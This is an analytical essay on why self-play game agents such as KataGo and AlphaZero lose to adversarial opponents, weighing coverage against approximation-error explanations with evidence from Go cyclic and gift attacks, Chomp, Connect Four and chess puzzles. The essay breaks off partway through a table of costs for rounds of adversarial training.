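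KataGo was especially weak in simple endgames with long corridors (narrow strips of unsettled points), where it often chose a small capture worth slightly less than the best move. This is good evidence for approximation error, because KataGo trained on millions of games, and those that reach the end contain endgames. But the test puzzles combine many corridors of nearly equal value, which ordinary games may rarely do, and most of the errors involve half a point.

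### Whether better data removes the errors

The main objection to this view is that well-chosen data removes many of the errors. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tested this in Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, each move removes a square from a grid along with everything below it and to its right, and the player who takes the poisoned corner loses. Ordinary AlphaZero made at least one mistake in each of 60 test games in Connect Four and on each of two rectangular Chomp boards. On the 10-by-11 Chomp board, it chose a correct move 47% of the time.

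Kong and colleagues then kept the network and the search the same but added correct moves from an exact solver to the training signal. On the 10-by-11 board, all 793 moves that they could score were now correct. The network could therefore play these positions well, but ordinary self-play had not trained it to. Adding recent positions to the input, which helps in Nim, did not help in Chomp.

One possible reason for this failure is that the training data contains wrong results. In Connect Four, ordinary AlphaZero won 14% of the test positions that it should have lost, because its opponent, a copy of itself, also made mistakes. In a training game, each such win would train the value network toward the wrong answer, and more games of this quality would not necessarily correct it.

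Defenders of the approximation-error view can reply that the solver did not remove all the errors. In Connect Four it raised the share of correct moves only from 79% to 85%, and no game was perfect. On the 10-by-11 Chomp board, the improved agent played perfectly from the starting position but chose correctly in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves. Correcting an agent's play in the positions it normally meets can leave errors elsewhere, and an opponent may look for them.

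Full-sized Go also has no exact solver to give the right answers. Lan and colleagues suggest training on the errors their search finds. But their search used the strongest version of KataGo to check for errors, and that version could make the same mistakes. To reduce this risk, they had to give it the best move from the original position.

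## Where the two views disagree and how to test them

Both views accept that an exploited agent's network is badly wrong in the positions where it loses, but they disagree about why training didn't correct it. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because "unvisited" cannot simply mean that a position never came up in training. KataGo plays well in countless positions that are new to it. Even in much smaller games, most positions can be rare in training. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) trained AlphaZero agents on Oware, a board game in which players capture seeds, and found that most positions in training occurred only once.

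"Unvisited" must therefore mean "unlike the positions visited in training", and how similar two positions are depends on how the network generalises. Suppose a certain trap often appears in the top left corner of the board during training but never in the bottom right. A network that applies the same weights at every point will carry over most of what it learns about the trap to the bottom right, while a network with separate weights for each point will carry over little. The same games then cover the bottom-right trap only for the first network. The ratio that Zhang, Bai and Jiang use to measure coverage also depends on the network, since it is a maximum over the functions that the learner can represent.

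Unvisited game states make an agent exploitable only when its network generalises wrongly to them. Approximation errors often persist because the self-play games provided too little training signal to correct them.

### An error bound that contains both

Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, proved a bound in which coverage and approximation error appear as two factors of one product. A zero-sum Markov game moves from state to state according to the players' choices, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The program they analyse learns in rounds. In each round it picks the best strategy according to its current values, then estimates new values for that strategy. After many rounds, and if it makes no errors in picking the strategy, the simplest form of the bound is

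exploitability ≤ [2γ / (1 − γ)²] · C · ε

- Exploitability is here an average over a chosen set of starting states.
- ε is the value error. In each round, take the gap between the values the program stores and the values it was trying to compute, and average it over the training distribution. ε is the largest of these averages.
- C is the concentrability coefficient. For each number of steps j, let c(j) be the largest possible ratio between the chance of reaching a state after j steps and that state's share of the training distribution. The maximum runs over all states and over everything both players could do. C is a weighted average of c(1), c(2) and so on.
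- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The fraction containing γ is large when γ is close to 1, because errors from one round feed into the next.

As in Cui and Du's theorem, a state that the players can reach but training never includes makes the coefficient infinite and removes the guarantee. The condition here is stricter than Cui and Du's, which considers deviations by only one player at a time. Perolat and colleagues also give a version without C, in which ε is the largest error in any state instead of an average, so an agent that is accurate in every state does not need good coverage.

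The bound is too loose to predict an actual agent's performance. With γ = 0.99, the fraction is 2 × 0.99 / 0.01², or 19,800. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, no strategy can fall short of optimal play by more than 2, so the bound is informative only when C · ε is below about 0.0001. Lagoudakis and Parr (2002), in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, call their own bounds of this type more motivational than practical and add that nobody can compute the error term for a game with many states.

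Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, proved a related bound that splits the error into parts. One part shrinks with more rounds of training. Another shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4), where N is the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. A third is the capacity limit, the smallest error that any permitted setting of the weights could reach. Concentrability coefficients multiply all of these parts. Zhao and colleagues note that such a coefficient can be as large as the number of states, and that some dependence on it is unavoidable.

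Their bound separates three remedies. More games with the same mix of positions reduce sampling error. Games with more of the losing positions reduce the concentrability coefficient. A different network can reduce the error from limited capacity.

### A mistake in 0.1% of training

Suppose that one kind of position fills 0.1% of the training distribution. In these positions the player to move is lost, so the true value is −1, but the value network gives 0, an even game. Everywhere else it is exactly right. Its average error is

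0.001 × 1 = 0.001

which looks excellent. An opponent who can force such a position in every game raises its share from 0.1% to 100%, a ratio of 1,000. The product of the ratio and the average error is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the opponent meets the full error.

If the same kind of position instead fills 10% of training, with the same wrong value, the average error rises to 0.1, the ratio falls to 10, and the product is still 1. The damage the opponent can do does not depend on how rare the positions are. Rarity does affect how strongly training corrects the mistake, since there are now a hundred times as many examples of it. If the positions never occur, the average error is zero, the ratio is infinite, and the training games contain no direct evidence of the problem.

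The 0.1% case is compatible with both views. In KataGo's main run, 0.1% of the training positions would be about 241,000. A defender of the coverage view can argue that this share is tiny and easily outweighed by the other 99.9%. A defender of the approximation-error view can reply that a network that still gets the answer wrong after 241,000 examples has a problem with learning.

### Two questions and five tests

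Researchers can replace the argument over labels with two tests. The first is whether more data of the same kind fixes the mistake, and the second is whether the fix carries over to variants the agent has not trained on. If both happen, the agent mainly lacked experience. If more data does not help, the cause may be the network or the training signal. If more data fixes only the positions the agent practised, the network has learned those cases without learning what they have in common, and an opponent can look for another variant.

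Five tests bear on these questions.

| Test | Expected result if training lacked the position | Expected result if the network misjudges positions it trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often the kind of position occurs in training games | It is absent or very rare | It is fairly common |
| Start training games from the position, then test on held-out variants | The error disappears, in the variants too | The error stays, or disappears only in the practised positions |
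| Train a different network on the same games | The error stays | The error shrinks or moves elsewhere |
| Change one feature of the position | The error grows as the position becomes more unusual | The error appears or vanishes with one feature, even in ordinary positions |
| Compare the network with an exact solution | Errors cluster in rarely visited positions | Errors also occur in common positions |

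Researchers must define the kind of position whose visits they will count before they look at the results. Otherwise, they can always define it so that the losing positions fall outside training. They must also count visits in training games, because agents usually choose their moves less randomly in matches. When Neumann and Gros made their Connect Four agents choose moves with very little randomness, 75% to 90% of all visits were to positions from a few games that the agents kept repeating.

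Neumann and Gros ranked positions by how often AlphaZero agents met them and found that frequency fell roughly in proportion to 1/n^α, where n is the rank and α lies between 0.8 and 1.0. With α = 1, the thousandth most common position occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one. In Connect Four, they compared the value network with an exact solver and found that the network's error tended to rise with rank. The rarer positions came later in the game and were easier, taking the solver far less time. How often the agents had met a position therefore predicted the error better than its difficulty did, which supports the coverage view. But larger networks were closer to the solver's values, which supports the approximation-error view.

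**Starting games from the position.** This test needs variants of the position that are held out of training, which are easy to omit. Tsai and colleagues kept a store of the positions that their agents misjudged most and restarted training games from them. They measured the error in each position as the average squared gap between the search's value and the final result over the rest of the game. On a 9-by-9 Go board, the error fell from 0.655 when a position entered the store to 0.296 just before it left. In Hex, a game of connecting two sides of a board, it fell from 0.848 to 0.657. Part of this fall would happen without any learning, because a position enters the store after a game with unusually high error, and the next game from it will tend to have lower error. These figures also cover only the positions that the agents replayed.

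If the agent fails to improve, the cause is also unclear, because training games that end with the wrong result can reinforce the mistake. Zhou and Riis point out that even a modest rate of wrong labels can keep a network from learning parity any better than guessing. Before concluding that the network is at fault, researchers can train it on correct answers for the same positions, from a solver where one exists, and see whether it learns them.

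**Changing the network.** Changing the network in self-play also changes the games it trains on. A test can isolate the effect of the design by training both networks on the same fixed set of games, but most published comparisons let each network generate its own. For example, Kong and colleagues tried to help AlphaZero at Chomp by showing it recent positions as well as the current one. On the 9-by-10 board, the share of correct moves fell from 61% to 48%, and either the added input or the new games could be responsible.

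Neumann and Gros found that Oware and Checkers agents grew stronger with network size up to a point and then weaker. In Oware, the larger networks evaluated late-game positions more accurately and openings less accurately. The largest network's error on openings fell early in training and later rose again. Neumann and Gros suggest that it forgot what it had learned about openings, whose correct values kept shifting as the agents changed, but retained what it had learned about endings, whose values were nearly constant.

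**Comparing with an exact solution.** A solver can show where an agent errs but not why. In sample games of Chomp on 9-by-9 and 10-by-10 boards, AlphaZero matched the solver on every turn where it had a winning move. On the 9-by-10 board, it was right 61% of the time. Game size cannot explain the difference, because the 9-by-10 board has fewer positions than the 10-by-10 one. On a square board, the first player wins by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two equal arms, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Two features of this strategy can explain the better play on square boards: the rule is simple to learn, and it keeps the game within a small set of positions that training can cover well. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to count how often training visited each position, as well as check the agent's moves against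 the solver.

### Chess puzzles as a model test

Zahavy and colleagues tested both questions with two sets of chess puzzles that confuse strong programs. The Penrose set contains 53 positions, and the agent must judge whether each is a win, a draw or a loss. It includes a well-known puzzle by the physicist Roger Penrose and many variants of it. In Penrose's puzzle, Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's king and four pawns. The pawns lock the position and all of Black's bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. The Challenge set contains puzzles that require a sequence of correct moves. The paper gives its size as 15, although the reported percentages fit 17.

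The researchers then changed where AlphaZero's training games began. Half started from the normal opening position and half from a randomly chosen puzzle. AlphaZero never received the solutions and had to find them through self-play. Later versions built on one another, adding later positions from the Challenge solutions, more random choice in the first 15 moves, and different settings of the counter for the fifty-move rule, under which a game without captures or pawn moves eventually ends in a draw.

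| Training | Challenge set solved | Penrose set solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Half of games start from puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Later positions added | 88.23% | 96.23% |
| More random early moves added | 94.11% | 96.23% |
| Counter settings added | 94.11% | 100% |

The network learned almost every puzzle with more data and no change to its design, so a capacity limit was not the cause. In the examples that Zahavy and colleagues examined, the value network became accurate, so the gain did not come only from search. The rise from 76% to 94% on the Challenge set also shows that starting from the right position may not be enough, because the agent must still find the winning or drawing line by trial and error.

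To see whether the fix carried over, they trained AlphaZero on 36 positions from the Penrose set and tested it on the other 17. When they split the set at random, the training positions included close relatives of the test positions, and AlphaZero solved 15 of the 17 test puzzles (88.24%). In the other experiment, it solved 2 of 17 (11.76%). The main text describes that experiment as training on one Penrose position and testing on another. But according to the appendix, the test puzzles were the original Penrose position and all its variants, and AlphaZero trained on everything else, including a second position by Penrose with a similar idea.

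The repair therefore worked on small variations of a familiar puzzle but not on a different puzzle built on the same idea. Defenders of the coverage view can call the second puzzle a new kind of position, while defenders of the approximation-error view can answer that a player who understood why a locked position is drawn would recognise the draw in both. On either view, this network generalised narrowly, so a developer who repaired an agent this way would have to supply each family of positions separately.

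The experiment used only 17 test puzzles, so each one is worth nearly six percentage points. Zahavy and colleagues also used a reduced training configuration that finishes in less than a day instead of a week and produces a much weaker player. Under the full configuration, with a search of 100 million positions per puzzle, ordinary AlphaZero solved about 45% of the Penrose set and 30% of the Challenge set. The weaker set-up may therefore explain much of the very low starting figures. The puzzles are also compositions designed to trick computers, and the experiment did not test whether an opponent could force such positions in a real game.

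The Penrose variants also illustrate the test of changing one feature. Zahavy and colleagues checked them with a web version of the chess program Stockfish that did not run at full strength. In versions where a rook replaced Black's queen, Stockfish recognised the draw when Black had one bishop, but judged Black to be winning with two or three. The extra bishops control only dark squares and do not affect the result, so the error appears to depend on how much material Black has. This fits the approximation-error view. But several bishops on squares of the same colour are also very rare in chess, so adding them changed both the amount of material and how unusual the position was. A cleaner test would add the same material in a form common in ordinary games.

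### Causes that fit neither view

Some losses have causes that lie outside both explanations, and the five tests can mislead anyone who overlooks them.

Scripted rules can also cause exploits. Developers of agents for complicated video games sometimes write fixed rules for certain decisions, such as which equipment to buy. If an opponent exploits one of these rules, neither more training games nor a better network will change the rule. Replacing it and replaying the same situation would show whether it was responsible.

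Limits of the interface can have a similar effect. An agent may receive information only at intervals, or lack something its opponent can see, and it cannot learn to respond to an event that never reaches its input. Chess puzzles raise a small version of this problem, because AlphaZero's input normally includes the preceding positions, which a puzzle does not have. Zahavy and colleagues therefore removed this history at random from a fifth of the inputs during training, so that the network would not fail merely because the history was missing.

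An agent can also lose because its training rules differ from the rules of the match. Under some Go rules, players agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them. Under others, every stone on the board counts, so a player must capture dead stones before the game ends. A program trained under the first rules could have accurate values for them, correctly stop playing, and then lose under the second.

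The remaining cause is a set of strategies that beat each other in a circle. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock has only one situation to learn and may know exactly what each move earns against its current opponent, but it still loses to paper. If it retrains against paper, it learns scissors, which loses to rock, and so on. More games and a larger network do not stop the cycle, because the agent needs to mix its moves unpredictably.

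Strategies that beat each other in a circle are a more plausible cause of exploits in some games than in others. Perolat and colleagues note that when only one player acts in each state, some optimal strategy involves no randomness. An agent that loses a game of Go from a winning position has therefore made a mistake in at least one position, even if strategies beat each other in a circle in practice. Zahavy and colleagues found that elaborate methods of choosing training opponents did no better in chess than simple ones, and suggest that chess has few such circles. In poker, where players hide their cards, and in StarCraft II, where they act at the same time and see only part of the map, a predictable agent can lose even if none of its values are wrong.

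## Go: why KataGo loses to cyclic groups and to the gift attack

Researchers have studied two exploits of KataGo closely. In the cyclic attack, KataGo lets its opponent capture a large loop of its stones. In the gift attack, it gives the opponent two stones for nothing, which revives a dead group.

### The rules involved

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. An empty point that a group encloses is an eye. A group with two eyes is permanently alive, because the opponent would have to fill both and cannot play in either while the other is open. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is dead, and the opponent often leaves it on the board because they can capture it later. When two groups without two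 eyes surround each other, the players race to fill each other's liberties.

The superko rule forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, so that players cannot capture and recapture forever. Positional superko compares only the stones on the board. Situational superko also compares whose turn it is, so it allows a repeated board if a different player is to move than before.

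### Training an opponent for one frozen network

Wang and colleagues started their adversary from random weights and gave it a network with 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40. When the adversary looked ahead, it chose its own moves by the usual search but drew KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network, so it could plan to exploit mistakes that KataGo was likely to make.

Wang and colleagues first trained the adversary against an early, weak KataGo network without search, so that it would win some games to learn from. Once it won more than half its games, they moved it to a later network. After it reached the strongest network, they raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits. The adversary played about 1 million training games, under 2% of the 57 million used to train KataGo.

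The finished adversary used 600 visits a move in these tests:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 41 of 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 36 of 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but it is not a practical defence, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and went back to its last chance to win each one. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. But the fully trained adversary's attacks required KataGo to look further ahead. When this adversary beat KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 when an earlier adversary beat shallower search. In five positions from games that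 KataGo lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

The adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs, without any training against them. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program. People who learned the method did better: Pelrine beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits, and other players have beaten ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

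When Wu entered cyclic positions into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, all three badly misjudged them. He attributes the adversary's low win rates against other programs to over-specialisation: it had learned KataGo's habits so closely that it left weaknesses KataGo would miss but another program might exploit by chance. The misjudgment is therefore common to several separately trained programs, and only the adversary's way of reaching these positions is specific to KataGo. Those programs all learned from self-play and probably all use the same broad type of network, so the shared weakness does not favour either explanation.

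### A cyclic attack from start to finish

In one game that a Go expert on Wang's team analysed, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits and the adversary played White. White's odd opening moves soon put it behind, and KataGo's estimate of its winning chance passed 90% before move 10. At move 20, White began building a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal judgment the group was dead. Elsewhere White mostly stayed near the edges, and KataGo took control of the centre.

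From move 74, White used its dead stones to help set up an encirclement. Over the next hundred moves or so, it led KataGo's stones into a loop in the top left and closed in on them. Until White's move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop with a move that, in the expert's view, even someone who had played for a few months might find, but it played elsewhere. After that, the loop could not be saved. The game lasted another 109 moves, but KataGo had no chance of recovering.

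In games like this one, KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an amateur can defend by first capturing the small group inside the loop, which has few liberties and cannot be protected.

### Counting liberties around a loop

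Wu's explanation starts from KataGo's convolutional network, in which each point combines its own information with that of its immediate neighbours in every layer. Information therefore crosses the board mainly by passing from neighbour to neighbour over many layers. A natural way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals along the stones. If a stone receives a count of 3 from the east and has one liberty of its own, it passes 4 on to the west. Other signals do the same in the opposite direction.

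Suppose 20 stones stand in a row and each has one liberty of its own. The seventh stone from the left receives a count of 6 from its left and 13 from its right. Adding its own liberty gives the correct total of 20. The method also works for groups that branch, as long as no branch leads back to the rest of the group.

If the same 20 stones form a closed ring, a count moving around it never reaches an end, so it grows by one at every layer. After 40 layers each stone has received 40 from each side, which with its own liberty makes 81, although the group has only 20 liberties. To avoid this, the signals would have to record which liberties they had already included. A real network has separate weights in each layer and need not overcount by this much. But any large overcount would make a loop in danger look safe, and KataGo would then not play a move to save it.

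Wu thinks a correct method for loops would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn. He estimates that large loops that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the simple method is almost always right and replacing it in training would help little. In top professional play, such loops occur only once every few years and make the Go news when they do.

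Wu said he was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right. He added that even if the details were wrong, the main reason was the combination of a convolutional network and scarce data.

### Evidence for the explanation

Wu's most direct evidence comes from editing positions in which one group surrounds an enemy group. KataGo misjudged the surrounding group when it formed a closed loop, but not when Wu cut the loop and kept the inner group trapped. The result was the same whether most of the surrounding group's liberties lay outside the loop or were shared with the inner group.

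Wang and colleagues made similar edits, changing the colour of one or two stones or moving one stone by a single point. In each of three pairs of positions, one board had a complete loop and the other did not. The edit did not change the liberty counts or which groups were alive, and it changed the score by at most a point, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

The researchers also compared the network's internal signals on the paired boards. In the 26th layer, a few of the 256 channels (each a grid with one signal per board point) changed across the entire board when the loop was broken. The same channels differed between KataGo and a later version trained on cyclic positions. Moving a stone where the loop was already broken had no such effect. The layer-26 signals therefore depend on whether there is a loop, although the cause of the error may lie in earlier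 layers.

These edits show what triggers the error, but not why training failed to correct it. Cutting the loop also turns a rare kind of position into an ordinary one, so the error should vanish under either view.

### Objections

One objection is that double-counting cannot fully explain the failure, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside the group. Wu replied that this supports his theory, because KataGo solves those problems when there is no large loop and fails when there is one.

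KataGo's network also misjudges large groups that are not loops. Partway through training, the adversary of Wang and colleagues lured KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, usually not a loop, and surrounded it with stones that KataGo could capture at once. KataGo failed to recognize that the group was about to run out of liberties. This method beat KataGo's strongest network without search but won almost no games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It suggests a more general weakness in counting the liberties of large groups, with loops as the most damaging case. KataGo receives some liberty counts as hand-coded inputs because earlier programs sometimes overlooked the capture of very large groups, but those inputs did not prevent either kind of loss.

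KataGo also misjudges some loops that are missing one stone. If the network only passed counts from stone to stone, the counts should stop at the gap. The network may instead treat stones as connected when the opponent cannot easily separate them, as human players do, but no experiment has tested this.

Experiments with other network designs have not supported the part of Wu's theory that blames convolutions. Wang's team trained networks whose layers covered a wider area of the board, and the problem did not improve. This was a weak test, because those networks learned from old KataGo games in which loops were just as rare. Tseng and colleagues found that a Go program built on a vision transformer, a type of network that does not rely on passing information between neighbours, also lost to cyclic attacks. A transformer might learn a similar shortcut, so this does not rule out a faulty counting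 method. But it makes the convolutional design an unlikely root cause, and the scarcity of loops in self-play is now the better-supported half of Wu's account.

### Why the account joins both views

Wu's account combines the two views. Rarity explains why training left the mistake in place, but not why the mistake is so large. KataGo usually evaluates unfamiliar formations well because what it learned from common groups also applies to them, but the counting shortcut it learned from those groups fails on loops. If loops were common, training would penalise the shortcut, and if the network had learned a counting method that also worked for loops, their rarity would do no harm.

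Small loops fit the account but cannot separate the effect of the network from that of coverage, since both should make such loops easy. The ring of stones around a single-point eye is a closed loop. Wu expects the network to have no trouble with it because a few layers are enough to take in so small a shape, the network has to learn it to tell whether a group has two eyes, and such rings are extremely common in training games.

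It is also unclear whether large loops count as unvisited. Wu's figure is an upper estimate, which he supports by noting that such loops are rare in professional play. If it is right, about 57,000 of KataGo's 57 million training games would contain one, but the true number could be far smaller. Counting the loops in KataGo's own training games would settle the matter.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues found a second exploit when they trained a new adversary against the strongest KataGo network of December 2023. By then, KataGo had spent a year training partly on cyclic positions. The adversary won 91% of games against it at 512 visits, after using only 6% as much computing power as KataGo's training. Its method involves no loop and relies on a sequence that Go players call "sending two, returning one":

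1. KataGo adds a stone beside one of its own, so that its opponent can capture both.
2. The opponent captures the two stones by playing one.
3. KataGo would normally capture that one stone in return. But this would recreate the board as it was before step 1, so positional superko forbids it.
4. The opponent uses the extra time to make a second eye, and a group that was dead is now alive.

KataGo would gain nothing from the gift even without the superko rule. Under situational superko the recapture would be legal, because the board would repeat with the other player to move.

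*Positional adversarial training*, a web page of annotated games by the same team, follows one game in which KataGo estimated its winning chance at 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206 and did so repeatedly over the following moves, without harm. At move 263 the adversary made one eye for a dead group at the top of the board, so that another gift there would revive it. KataGo offered one at move 344. The adversary captured the stones at move 345, KataGo could not recapture, and the adversary completed the second eye at move 347. KataGo still appeared to be ahead, but at move 366 it made the same mistake on the left side, which decided the game.

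More search protects KataGo much better against the gift attack than against cyclic attacks. Wu describes the error as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, so a modest search can find the refutation. Pelrine reproduced the attack by hand when KataGo used 1 visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He could set up the shapes, but KataGo did not offer the gift. He also had to avoid leaving threats on the board, because KataGo could use one to change the position elsewhere and then recapture legally.

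Wu found that the network's raw outputs in these positions did not change when he switched from one superko rule to another, even though KataGo trains under several sets of rules and receives the current ones as input. Another input marks moves that superko makes illegal, but it does not mark the recapture at step 1, when the recapture is still legal.

According to Wu, the gift attack's shape and similar ones occur fairly often in real games. Usually the moves come in a different order, the superko rule does not matter, and the shape is harmless. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from these cases and has not learned that the rule reverses the result when one specific move order produces the same shape.

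The gift attack is closer to approximation error than the cyclic attack is. Large vulnerable loops are rare, but the gift shape is reasonably common, and the network gets it wrong despite having encountered similar positions many times. It has learned a shortcut that fails in an exceptional case.

The exception is still rare. It requires the shape, an order of moves that makes the recapture illegal, and a group whose life depends on the outcome. Wu estimates that the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Researchers who counted every appearance of the shape in KataGo's training games would probably conclude that training covered it, but they might find almost no cases in which superko decided the result. The gift attack is therefore evidence against the coverage view only if positions with the same local shape are the same kind of position.

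### Two exploits of end-of-game scoring

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training, and it beat KataGo's strongest network in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. It took one corner of the board and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. The rules counted dead stones left on the board, so KataGo received no points for areas that still contained them, although it could have captured them before passing.

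A human player who expects both sides to remove dead stones by agreement might well pass in the same position, but Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's settings for human-style play. KataGo had also trained on more data under these rules than under any other set, so a mismatch between training rules and match rules does not explain the losses.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its final move it predicted, on average, a win by about 134 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's network, though much smaller, predicted the final scores almost exactly. KataGo's limited capacity is therefore an unlikely cause, although the small network did not also have to play ordinary Go well. Wang and colleagues suspect that these games were very different from those in KataGo's self-play, which fits the view that exploits come from unvisited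 states. A crude script that played random moves around the edge of the board gives some support to this idea. It won 45% of its games when KataGo played Black without search, but it rarely won once KataGo searched with at least 4 visits.

Wang and colleagues stopped the attack with a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. The rule created another weakness, however, because in some standoffs the player who moves first loses stones and should pass. A different adversary learned to set up these standoffs and beat the modified program, but it lost to the original KataGo.

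Timbers and colleagues also found a fault at the end of the game when they trained a best response to a research copy of AlphaZero. In later results that Wang and colleagues cite, this best response won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits plays somewhere between the level of a top-300 human and slightly above the best humans.

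Timbers and colleagues guess that AlphaZero met such final boards early in training and then lost what it learned. If so, the exploit fits neither simple account, because the positions did occur in training but were missing from the recent games that shaped the final weights. Chess has no passing or territory counting, so this kind of exploit has no counterpart there. That may be one reason they found no exploits in their well-trained chess programs with the same method.

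## Go: what retraining and a new architecture did and did not fix

Tseng and colleagues tested two kinds of repair for KataGo's weakness to cyclic attacks. They added large loops to its training games, which should fix the weakness if it came from a lack of such loops, and they tried a different network design, which should do better if the original design was at fault. They then trained a new adversary against each repaired program, and every adversary found a way to win, usually with another cyclic attack.

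### Starting training games from cyclic positions

KataGo's developers made the first repair in December 2022, when they set 0.08% of self-play games in the main training run to start from hand-written positions based on the original cyclic attack. Online players then found other configurations, which the developers added, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

How much this changed the training distribution depends on how often large loops arise without help. The first batch less than doubled their number if they arise in 0.1% of games, the upper limit of Wu's estimate, but multiplied it by about 80 if they arise in 0.001%.

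The original attack soon stopped working. *Early adversarial training*, a web page by Wang's team, gives results for a KataGo network from May 2023, after five months of adversarial training. Playing without search, this network won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the original cyclic adversary, which had won every no-search game against the 2022 network. The researchers then fine-tuned the adversary by training it further against the May 2023 network. It began to win again, with a loop at the centre of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

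The same thing happened with later networks. In each row below, the adversary had trained against the network it faced.

| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with deeper search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before cyclic training | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

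The rising figures are not evidence that KataGo became easier to beat, because the adversaries differed in how long and how well they had trained. The adversary from the last row also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained against that network. Tseng and colleagues guess that the earlier adversary had settled by chance on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

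The step between the last two rows is the most informative. In February 2024 KataGo's developers added positions from the December adversary's games to the training data, and that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. They also added positions from the gift attack, whose win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to zero in 200 games. The cyclic repair took effect faster than the first one, which had needed several hundred million training steps. Yet 293 GPU-days of fine-tuning (a GPU-day is one day of computation on a V100 graphics processor) produced the adversary in the last row, which builds a larger, oblong loop. Training the May 2024 network had taken about 41,500 GPU-days. Including the earlier training it inherited, the adversary used 9% as much compute as the network.

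People could also still use the attack. Pelrine failed more than 20 times before he beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the narrow form of the attack. He then copied the larger loop and beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt, according to *Positional adversarial training*.

The network can learn to judge a cyclic position correctly once it has trained on similar positions, so no capacity limit prevents it from getting these particular cases right. These results do not show whether the remaining errors come from too little data. The few tenths of a percent devoted to cyclic positions is small compared with the roughly 14% of self-play games that KataGo starts from custom positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches.

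A few examples may have been enough to fix the weakness to the gift attack. The attack depends on one local shape and one order of moves, so there are far fewer variants to learn. But Tseng and colleagues did not train a new adversary to look for another version of it after the repair. Their next adversary started from a cyclic adversary.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second repair used far more cyclic games. Tseng and colleagues began with the June 2022 network and the original adversary and trained them in turn. In each round, the network played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then froze the improved network and trained the adversary to beat it. After nine rounds, they had a final network, v9, and a final adversary that v9 had never trained against.

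Preliminary tests guided the choice to play 18% of training games against the adversary. These games supplied about a tenth of the training data, because the network learns from both sides' moves in self-play and so gets twice as much policy data per game. In the tests, larger shares of adversary data often weakened the network at ordinary Go, and much smaller shares slowed its progress against the attack.

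With 256 visits, each network won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained against, and the later networks also beat all the earlier adversaries, whose games were still in the training data. But the win rates rarely reached 100%, although the adversaries played very weak Go apart from their one exploit. With only 4 visits, the networks remained vulnerable to adversaries they had already faced. During the ninth round, the network's win rate against its training opponent stayed at about 97% with 300 visits but rose from 49% to 74% with 8 visits.

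New adversaries did much better. The last one in the series won 59% of its games against v9 at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries without using any of the intermediate networks:

- One started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered loops. It still learned a cyclic attack, and won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. It had used less than 5% as much computing power as v9.
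- The other started from the finished cyclic adversary and learned to pass on its first few turns before building its loop. It won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

The repair therefore helped against some attacks when the network could search deeply, but it did not remove the weakness. It also made the network play worse against its predecessor. At 4,096 visits, v9 lost 66% of its games against the 2022 network it had started from, although it still played well above human level.

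The costs of the rounds show how uneven the contest was.

| Round | Defence (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | Most visits the network used during attack training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
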